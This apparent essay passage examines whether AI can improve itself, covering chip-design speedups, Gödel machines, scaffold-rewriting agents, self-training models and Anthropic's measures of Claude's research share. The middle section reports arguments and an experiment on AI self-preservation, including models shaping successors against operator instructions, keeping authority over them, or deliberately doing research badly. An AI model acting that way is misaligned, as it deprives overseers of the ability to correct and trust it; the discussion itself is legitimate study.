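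Vendors report very large speed-ups, such as Synopsys's figure of up to 50 times for producing checked Verilog. Wang points out that these figures apply to selected tasks and don't imply equal cuts in the time to deliver a chip. Suppose that design takes 24 months and everything after tape-out takes 12. An AI that did the design in two weeks would cut the total from 36 months to about 12 and a half, making delivery almost three times as fast. An AI a hundred times faster still would save less than two more weeks.

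### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Design still accounts for most of the recent improvement in AI chips. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), breaks down a roughly thousandfold increase over ten years in how fast a single Nvidia chip can run a neural network. The speed rose from about 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100.

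| Source of the gain | Factor | What software has to do to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | about 16 | Make models work with less exact numbers |
| More complex instructions | about 12.5 | Express the work as operations on whole blocks of numbers |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | about 2 | Set weights to zero in a pattern that the chip can skip |
| Manufacturing process | about 2.5 | Little or nothing |

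The factors multiply to 1,000, and the first three multiply to 400. Complex instructions help because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. Dally puts that overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.5 for a single multiply-and-add. A newer instruction that multiplies two small grids of numbers does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same overhead.

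Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extends the comparison to twelve years and a 5,000-fold gain. Over that period, number formats contribute a factor of 32 and the manufacturing process only 3. Another factor of 2 comes from packaging two pieces of silicon together and counting them as one chip, which is hardly a design improvement in the usual sense.

These are peak rates. They count an 8-bit multiplication on the H100 as equal to a 32-bit one on the K20X, and the factor for sparsity applies only to networks with enough zeros in the right places. The split between design and manufacturing is also partly a convention. Dally measures manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt, but smaller transistors also made room for the new circuits, so one could reasonably credit manufacturing with more of the gain.

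Someone who thinks chip design is software can point out that at least 400 of the 1,000 came from better information. But all four factors came in new chips, so that information did not help a company that kept its K20X chips.

Software also made existing chips faster. Dally's 2023 slides show that it sped up training on A100 chips by up to 2.5 times in about two and a half years, as much as manufacturing contributed to the ten-year total. Dally said in 2026 that six months of tuning the code made the same H100 hardware 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Some of a new chip's apparent advantage therefore appears only after programmers have learned to use it.

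### Low-precision arithmetic

The largest factor in Dally's list, the use of shorter numbers, is also the hardest to assign to either hardware or software. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. The same is true of a multiplying circuit, so going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 saves a factor of four each time, or 16 in all. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, which is close to the same ratio.

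A chip needs circuits for the shorter format to get this saving, but the format is useful only if the neural network still works, which depends largely on software. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If a network's weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8, spreading the 16 values evenly over that range leaves gaps of about 0.11, which is coarse when most weights are close to zero. One remedy is to cover only the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and move any weight outside it to the nearest end. The few large weights become less accurate, but the gaps shrink to about 0.03, and the average error falls. Dally says that choosing the range well makes four bits almost as good as six would normally be.

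A second remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale factor with every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits in total. Programmers can calculate the scale factors for a network's weights in advance, but the chip needs extra circuitry to apply them at full speed.

An older chip without 4-bit arithmetic can still store 4-bit weights to save memory, but it has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. A new chip can do 4-bit arithmetic very quickly, but the model's answers get worse without the accompanying software. The order in which the hardware and software developed also varies. According to Dally, Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its chips around 2015 because people training neural networks were already using 16-bit numbers, whereas the 4-bit format depended on methods that Nvidia's own researchers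 had published before the chip came out.

The rule that a software change leaves the installed chips in place still works here. Rounding the weights is a software change, and adding a 4-bit multiplier is a hardware change. But when a gain needs both changes, the rule can't determine how much of it is due to each.

### If making chips were like copying files

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that would make having a design almost as good as having the product. Turing's universal machine reads the description of another machine and imitates it, while von Neumann's *universal constructor* reads the description from a tape and builds the machine from parts in its surroundings. If it also has a device for copying tapes and a tape that describes the whole apparatus, it can build a second constructor and give it a copy of the tape.

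A chip factory can make almost any chip whose layout file follows its rules, but it takes months and can't make another factory. If making a chip took seconds and cost almost nothing, an AI could replace its chips as easily as its code. We could still call the chips hardware, but we could infer little from that about how fast the AI could improve. Chips would still differ from code in that each new chip needs material, space and electricity, while a copied program uses a machine that already exists.

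FPGAs already come close to this for a single chip, with some loss of speed and efficiency. Loading a better version of Redwood counts as a software change while Redwood runs on an FPGA, but if Architect Labs has a factory make it as a dedicated chip, the next improvement to the same Verilog will count as a hardware change.

New designs for the chips that do most AI work still take a long time to reach use. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) classes chip design as "virtual" work, like programming, but treats it separately from software because its results take longer to arrive. It estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. A better design also benefits only the chips made from it.

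Suppose an AI finishes a chip design today and the first large batch arrives in a year. In the meantime, its developers could train four new models, one after another, each better at designing chips than the last. All four would have to train on the old chips, and by the time the new chips arrived, the fourth model could probably improve on their design.

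## What it means for a program to reprogram itself

An AI that keeps improving its software while it waits for new chips has to change its own program or write another one. An old objection is that a program can't really do either, because it only follows the instructions people gave it.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace made this point in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) gave several replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

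Lovelace had seen no machine that could think for itself, but that is weak evidence that none could exist. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer that could think for itself. Turing also denied that following instructions makes a machine predictable. Machines often surprised him because he had not worked out the consequences of what he knew, though people tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned a short program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

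Turing also compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance dies away. Above a critical size, it grows until it destroys the pile, and Turing asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in the same way. The analogy is close to Good's explosion, which Good described fifteen years later, but Turing did not claim that it was a convincing argument.

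Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and he suggested writing a simpler "child" program and teaching it instead. It seems paradoxical that learning could change a machine's rules, since those rules should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. Turing answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, with "only an ephemeral validity", and he drew a parallel with the US Constitution. Presumably he meant that Congress can replace an ordinary law while the procedure for making laws stays the same.

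A program of five lines shows both kinds of rule:

1. Set the total to 0.
2. Add 1 to the total.
3. Print the total.
4. Double the number in line 2.
5. Go back to line 2.

The program first prints 1. Line 4 then changes line 2 to "Add 2 to the total", so the program prints 3, and after that 7 and 15. The permanent rule is built into the processor, which always fetches the next instruction and carries it out. Line 2 is a temporary rule, which the program changes just by following its instructions.

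A programmer could get the same output from a program that never changes its own instructions. Line 2 would add a number stored elsewhere in memory, and line 4 would double that number. Whether a program rewrites itself or only updates its data therefore depends partly on how the programmer wrote it. Neural networks resemble this second version, because training changes their weights but not the code that runs them.

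Early programmers used self-modifying code to save memory, and the Linux operating system still changes some of its own instructions at startup to suit the processor. Neither practice leads to an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy distinguishes self-modification, which may only disguise a virus, from self-improvement. He calls self-improvement "recursive" only when the system also gets better at improving itself. In his example, an optimizing compiler applied to its own code might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second time, and soon no faster at all.

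Yampolskiy also sets out an argument, similar to Lovelace's objection, that no program can give itself a new ability. If a program could rewrite itself into one that solves a certain problem, the rewriting would be part of its way of solving the problem, so the original program could already solve it. But this works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, however long it took". A program that spends a year rewriting itself and can then solve such problems in an hour each has improved in the sense that matters for an explosion.

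### The recursion theorem

The five-line program changes itself blindly. A program that looked for ways to improve its own code would need a description of that code, and it can seem impossible for a program to contain one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* introduces the puzzle with factories. A car factory must be more complex than a car, since it holds the instructions for building the car as well as the tools. By the same reasoning, a factory that makes copies of itself would have to be more complex than itself. A program that contained its own full text would likewise seem to need another copy inside that one, and so on forever.

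The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that a program can work on its own description. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) explains that, by Kleene's recursion theorem, for every task a program can perform on the description of a program, there is a program that performs it on *its own* description. The task could be to print the description, measure its length or search it for wasted steps.

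The trick is to use one piece of text twice. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first half of the line stores a template under the name s. In the template, %r marks a gap for text in quotation marks, and %% stands for a single % sign. The second half fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The template is both the pattern and the text inserted into it, so the line does not need a copy inside a copy. Von Neumann's self-building machine likewise uses its tape both as instructions to follow and as something to duplicate.

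In practice, a program can often just open the file that holds its code. The theorem matters because it removes the objection of principle. But having a description of a program is much easier than knowing how to improve it. Fenner uses the same theorem to prove that no program can turn every program into the shortest one that does the same job:

1. Suppose there were such a shortener. By running it on every program in turn, we could list shortest-possible programs of ever greater length.
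2. Write a program, R, that obtains its own description and goes through this list until it finds a program longer than R.
3. R then does whatever that longer program does.
4. R is therefore a shorter program that does the same job, so the longer one was not the shortest possible after all.

This rules out a perfect shortener for all programs, but it doesn't stop an AI from shortening or speeding up many particular programs, including its own.

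Yampolskiy also worries that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. The recursion theorem partly answers this, since a program's text can be far smaller than the memory it uses while running. A full simulation needs extra memory, but an AI can instead run an edited copy on another computer and see how well it performs.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned these ideas into a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but does so only after proving that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it roughly as follows:

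1. The initial code has two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and may do so badly. The other searches for proofs.
2. The code includes axioms, the statements from which proofs begin. They describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what the initial code is, and whatever the designers know about the surroundings. They also define a *utility function*, u, which scores how well things are expected to go, after subtracting the cost of computing.
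3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for one of them, that u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The initial code can include a full description of itself for the same reason that the line of Python can print itself.

The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a proof shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal", given the utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent. Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's routines and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, it is almost certainly worth making. But the best rewrite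 can make the machine less intelligent. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, the text of a lecture, presents the design as in some sense a formal version of Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion. The design formalizes self-improvement but not acceleration. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that any rewrite the machine makes is worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that the first rewrite will come soon or that later ones will come faster.

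Finding the first proof could take an extremely long time. The initial searcher runs programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a much smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that would succeed is twenty instructions long, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search takes on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to speed up the search, but it would first have to find a proof with the slow one.

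The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. However fast it searches, the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much with such improvements either. I think he dismisses them too quickly, because programmers routinely improve code by testing it, without proving anything, as does AlphaEvolve. Some of Schmidhuber's earlier systems also worked this way, undoing changes to themselves unless rewards had come faster since.

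The hardware axioms bear most directly on whether software can improve separately. A proof that one routine is better than another depends on how long each takes, which depends on the chip. If someone moved the program to a different processor, its hardware axioms could become false and its proofs worthless. Real chips also make occasional errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version would prove only that a statement holds with a certain probability.

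A Gödel machine needs an accurate description of its hardware to improve its software, but it does not need to change the hardware. It can rewrite almost everything in its memory, apart from a few items that the hardware controls, such as the record of elapsed time. Schmidhuber also allows for hardware improvement. A machine with a hundred-year lifetime and a hard problem to solve might prove that it should spend ten of those years building a faster computer.

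### Six grades of self-modification

Today's AI systems can change themselves at several levels. In this table, "existing chips" means that the change uses computing time but needs no additional hardware.

| What the AI changes | Example | What stays fixed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or context (the text it reads as it works) | It notes that a test takes ten minutes, and reads the note next time | Scaffold code, weights, training code, chips | Very little, on existing chips |
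| Scaffold | It rewrites its tool for searching files | Weights, training code, chips | Little for the edit, more for testing it; existing chips |
| Weights | It writes practice problems and trains further on its best answers | Training code, usually the network's layout, chips | A training run on existing chips, from minutes to months |
| Training code | It finds a better rule for adjusting weights | Present weights, until another training run; chips | Experiments and then a training run, on existing chips |
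| Successor | It designs and trains a new network | The old system, unless someone deletes it; chips | Usually a full training run on existing chips |
| The machine | It designs a faster chip, which a factory makes | Possibly all the software | New chips |

Only the last grade requires new chips by definition. The other five can all happen on a fixed stock of chips, but they compete for it. While chips are training a successor, they can't run experiments or serve customers.

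A deeper change isn't always more useful. A note reminding an AI to run the tests before it reports success could help more than a week of further training. The note is stored as data but works as an instruction, much like the stored number in the second version of the five-line program. But it helps only a system that reads it, whereas a better training method can help every model trained afterwards.

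Yampolskiy counts it as recursive improvement when an AI engineers a faster kind of memory, but not when it acquires more of the kind it already has. He adds that better hardware tends to speed a system up, while getting better at self-improvement requires new algorithms. I think this contrast is too sharp, because an AI that runs twice as fast may find its next improvement in half the time, whether the speed came from an algorithm or a chip.

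It can also be hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two versions of a system when one is better at chess and the other at poker. An AI can test a change to a file-searching tool within minutes by running the old and new versions on the same files. But to judge a new training method, it has to train a network, and a method that works on a small network may fail on a large one.

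### Whether building a successor counts

Suppose two companies compute the same improved weights for the same AI. One saves them over the old file, while the other saves them under a new name and deletes the old file. The first AI seems to have modified itself and the second to have built a successor, but the companies' chips did the same calculations and produced identical AIs. It would be strange to say that only the first case could lead to an intelligence explosion.

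Good's argument requires only a chain of ever better designers, and the first and last systems in it need not be the same individual. The same is true of a later version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which, as Yampolskiy recounts, assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI. Yampolskiy wonders what "self" refers to once new code has replaced most of the old, and suggests the term "recursive source-code improvement" instead. The term fits present systems poorly, since their abilities lie mostly in their weights rather than their source code, but it avoids the question of whether the improved system is still the same one.

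Whether an AI modifies itself or builds a successor therefore hardly matters to the speed of an intelligence explosion, though it could affect whether the AI is willing to take part.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates a well-known argument that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A better successor may serve that goal, but it may also replace the system that built it. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He argues that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that an AI smarter than people threatens people.

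Salib, who posts on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, argued that an AI faces this danger whether it edits itself or builds a new system. In both cases, the new system might not share the old one's goals, and if it didn't, it would not want to change back. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav use the title term for the general problem an AI faces in building more capable successors that are aligned with it. An AI in this position has reason to care whether its goals survive, and calling the new system "itself" does not ensure that they will.

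A Gödel machine handles the problem by adopting a new utility function only if it can prove that the change scores better by the old one. But Yampolskiy points to Löb's theorem as an obstacle. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that relied on proofs would therefore struggle to show that a successor using the same axioms would never prove something false and act on it.

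Salib's argument is weaker for some improvements, such as giving the same answers in half the time, because they give an AI little reason to fear that its goals will change. The argument also assumes that the AI cares enough about its goals or survival to hold back from improving itself. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to preserve and expand human knowledge but places no value on its own existence. It would report its own weaknesses and support a more capable replacement, whereas a self-preserving AI might withhold information to make itself harder to replace. But even the indifferent AI would have reason to resist a successor that did not care about knowledge.

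Others treat identity as a matter of degree. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that a rational AI would welcome upgrades to its abilities but resist changes that wiped its long-term memory or overwrote its character. Drastic retraining of the same network could then count as destruction, while a new network that kept the old memories and character might count as survival. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) points out that a system that can edit itself thoroughly enough can also edit whatever it uses to judge whether it is still the same system, so its own verdict afterwards would prove little.

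Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI's idea of itself can affect how it builds a successor. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models with different conceptions of what they are, such as a set of weights, a family of models or a goal. When a successor could share what the model identified with, the model made it a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instructions. It also usually gave the successor its own self-conception. Models less often kept authority over the successor after retirement. The base model never did, and models that identified with a family or a goal did in 8–10% of cases. The models had been given influence over their successors in these test scenarios, so we can't infer from these rates how often a deployed AI would do the same.

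An AI's reluctance would delay an explosion only if the AI could act on it. A company can order a new training run without its current model's approval, although a model that does much of the research could deliberately do it badly. If several AIs could build successors, one willing AI would be enough to start the chain.

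## How far AI systems now reprogram themselves

AI systems already change themselves at most of the six levels above, but people still decide which parts a system may change and how to test whether a change helped. The best-documented experiments are on the scaffold, because it is ordinary code that a language model can read and edit.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows its name from Schmidhuber's design but relies on tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built it out of coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and a scaffold that lets the model read, write and run code. It works as follows:

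1. An archive starts with a single agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files.
2. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive to be a parent.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes up one general improvement as a request to a programmer.
4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
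5. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough.
6. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system doesn't always pick the best agent as the parent. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

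An agent that solves half its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the system still picks it half as often as the first. Picking low-scoring agents is useful because an edit that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. On one benchmark, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

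Over 80 rounds, the agents improved their own tools so that they could view selected lines of a file and replace one piece of text without overwriting the rest. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gains on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python programs, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran restricted versions of the system for comparison.

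| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive: the latest working agent edits itself | 23% | 14% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many scaffolds and keeping the good ones, and little more than a third came from letting improved agents do the editing. The contribution of self-editing may be even smaller, since the full run cost about $22,000 and the restricted one about $10,000. However, there is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent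 made every edit.

The Polyglot gain is also smaller on the full benchmark, where the winning agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The full benchmark is a fairer test because the 50 tasks had guided the search, so some of the winning agent's score on them was probably luck.

The underlying models stayed frozen throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and was used for the SWE-bench tests, while o3-mini was used for the Polyglot tests. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than all 80 rounds of editing had achieved. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved scaffold added only 1.3 points. The scaffold mattered far more on SWE-bench, where the starting version solved 19% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the improved version solved 59.5%. The value of a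 better scaffold therefore depends heavily on the model inside it.

### Improving the way an agent improves

People wrote the instructions that o1 followed to turn a failed task into a request, and the agents could not change those instructions. This did little harm in coding, where an agent that gets better at the tasks also gets better at editing itself. But an agent that gets better at judging research papers doesn't become a better programmer.

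Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, dealt with this by combining the part of an agent that does the task with the part that makes improvements, and letting the agent edit both. They ran each version five times and reported the median result.

One task was to predict which papers AI conferences had accepted. The agents improved from 0% to 71% correct on new papers, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent designed by people. Part of this gain was trivial, since the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. But when the agents could not change the part of themselves that makes improvements, the median score was still zero after 100 rounds. The original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after people rewrote its instructions for the task. The difference from 71% was not statistically significant, so self-editing did about as well here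 as human customization.

In another task, agents wrote the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rules for making it walk, and were then tested on writing a rule that would get its body as high as possible. The evolved agents almost always wrote rules that made the robot jump, while agents from the customized older system often wrote rules that only made it stand tall.

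The most interesting experiment tested whether better ways of improving carry over to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze the part that makes improvements, and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original version of that part typically made no progress, whereas the evolved versions made substantial gains. Their changes to themselves included a lasting memory and a way of tracking how well earlier versions had performed.

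This is good evidence that an AI can improve its own method of improvement. But the models and tests were fixed, and so was the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown that such improvement speeds itself up.

Other projects vary the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent study its attempts at several tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, before it edits itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the performance of whole families of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

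### Models that write their own training data

SEAL, a system from MIT, lets a model influence its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used it to teach new facts to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. Ordinary training code trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those statements.
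3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system tries several self-edits for each passage and keeps the one that led to the best answers.
5. It then trains the original model to write more self-edits like the winners.

The model therefore practises writing lessons for itself. This table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
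|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Practice added 7.3 points when the model learned one passage at a time, but only 2.8 when it learned 200 together. The first two rounds produced most of the benefit, and later rounds added less and less.

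In a second experiment, a smaller model had to solve puzzles in which a few examples show how one grid of cells turns into another. In each self-edit, the model chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples and set details such as how strongly each training step should change its weights. Practice raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. But the test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and all eight were chosen because the model could solve them with suitable settings. Settings devised by people solved all eight.

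Each trial of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system must train and test a model to see whether the edit helped. One round of practice on the facts took 750 trials and about six hours on two H100 chips. This uses far less computation than training a leading model, but is much slower than saving a note to memory.

In SEAL, people also fix the method for updating the model, and the model supplies only training data and settings for it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers data or rewrites the scaffold, but the study restricts its model in the same way.

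### Why weights are harder to edit than source code

A more serious limitation of SEAL is forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its scores on earlier ones gradually fell. A toy network with two weights shows why. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. If a = 2 and b = 3, it outputs 5 for the inputs (1, 1) and 2 for (1, 0).

Now suppose the first answer should be 6. Training raises both weights equally, because both contributed equally to the error, giving a = 2.5 and b = 3.5. This corrects the first answer but changes the second from 2 to 2.5. Someone who understood the network would have raised only b, to 4, which corrects the first answer without changing the second.

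It is easy to see which weight to change in a model with only two, but much harder in a large model, because weights have no names or comments and the effect of each one depends on a great many others. In an ordinary program, a programmer who wants to alter one feature can search for the relevant function by name, read the comments and change a few lines.

A model also has far too many weights to read, and Zweiger and colleagues note that it can't feasibly take them as input. Even if each weight took up only one token, 7 billion weights would fill a million-token input 7,000 times. An AI with access to the file of weights could easily write a program that changes particular numbers in it but, like people, it would struggle to know which ones to change.

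Interpretability research, the study of what the parts of a network do, has made some direct editing possible. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues identified layers of a GPT model that were important for recalling facts, and changed the weights in one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later methods edit thousands of facts at once. Some are also designed to leave other answers unchanged, like raising only b in the toy network. Zweiger and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible remedy for forgetting.

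Researchers can also intervene while a model runs. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The intervention changed the network's temporary activity but not its weights.

Such methods can replace a fact or push a model towards a topic. They are much less useful for improving a broad skill such as programming, which seems to depend on weights throughout the network. Training can improve broad skills because it calculates how each weight affects the score, even if no one knows what the weight does. An AI that wants better weights will therefore usually choose data and settings and start a training run, as human engineers do.

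### Faster training code

Training code is ordinary software, so a model can edit it directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

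Claude might not be able to make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast, because engineers have already worked a lot on that code and there is less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve's improvement to a heavily used operation at Google, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The test also has a fixed goal and a clear measure of success, and research on new training methods often lacks both.

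### How much of the next model Claude builds

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction, with people still supervising (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Claude did large parts of the work under close human direction in about 90% of research and development, which presumably includes the 26%. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

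The estimate relies on Anthropic's models to judge who led the work, and Anthropic's models also did the work. If the judging models consistently gave Claude too much credit, the 26% would be too high, but the steep rise since February would still be real. The result also depends on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks, because it is hard to weigh a hundred small repairs against one decision about the next model's design. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

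Claude writes a much higher share of Anthropic's code. The company says the share was in the low single digits before early 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites a figure of 90% from the company's stock market listing documents, and 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September.

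These figures are weak evidence of how much faster the research is going. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

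AI can make coding much faster while speeding up research far less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% as long as before, a speedup of only about 1.6 times. AI also makes it worthwhile to write code that nobody would otherwise have written, which increases the amount of code without necessarily speeding up the main work.

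金融界 reports that daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. If this figure uses the same measure as the earlier one, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it seems very unlikely that research sped up nearly as much. But Anthropic sees a drastic acceleration as imminent, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

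Staff surveys are another way to estimate the gain, though not a very reliable one. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its researchers how much they could produce with Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already called the results of an earlier Anthropic survey about model use weak evidence. It cited the small sample and the way the questions were asked, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

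These figures all come from Anthropic. The company has urged other developers to publish the same measurements using a public method, which would allow comparisons with OpenAI and others. Without a shared method, one company could easily describe work as "led by AI" that another would call "AI-assisted".

### Writing code and deciding what to build

A beginning engineer might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under load, and a senior one usually decides what the team should build next. According to Anthropic's evidence, Claude now does the first two kinds of work well, but people are still considerably better at choosing goals.

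The same division appears among the company's customers. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Models seem to be getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases, and that of the best model from April 2026 in 64%. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, so the results are useful for comparing the models with each other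 but don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers.

Claude has also carried out a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of agents' time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

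Anthropic argues that progress in AI may not depend much on AI choosing the problems, because brilliant new ideas are rare and most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A few people setting directions for thousands of agents could therefore still make very rapid progress. This is plausible, but AI research would then be extremely productive while still depending on people.

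The table lists what each system got from outside. None of them required new chips.

| Case | People supplied | Existing chips supplied | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
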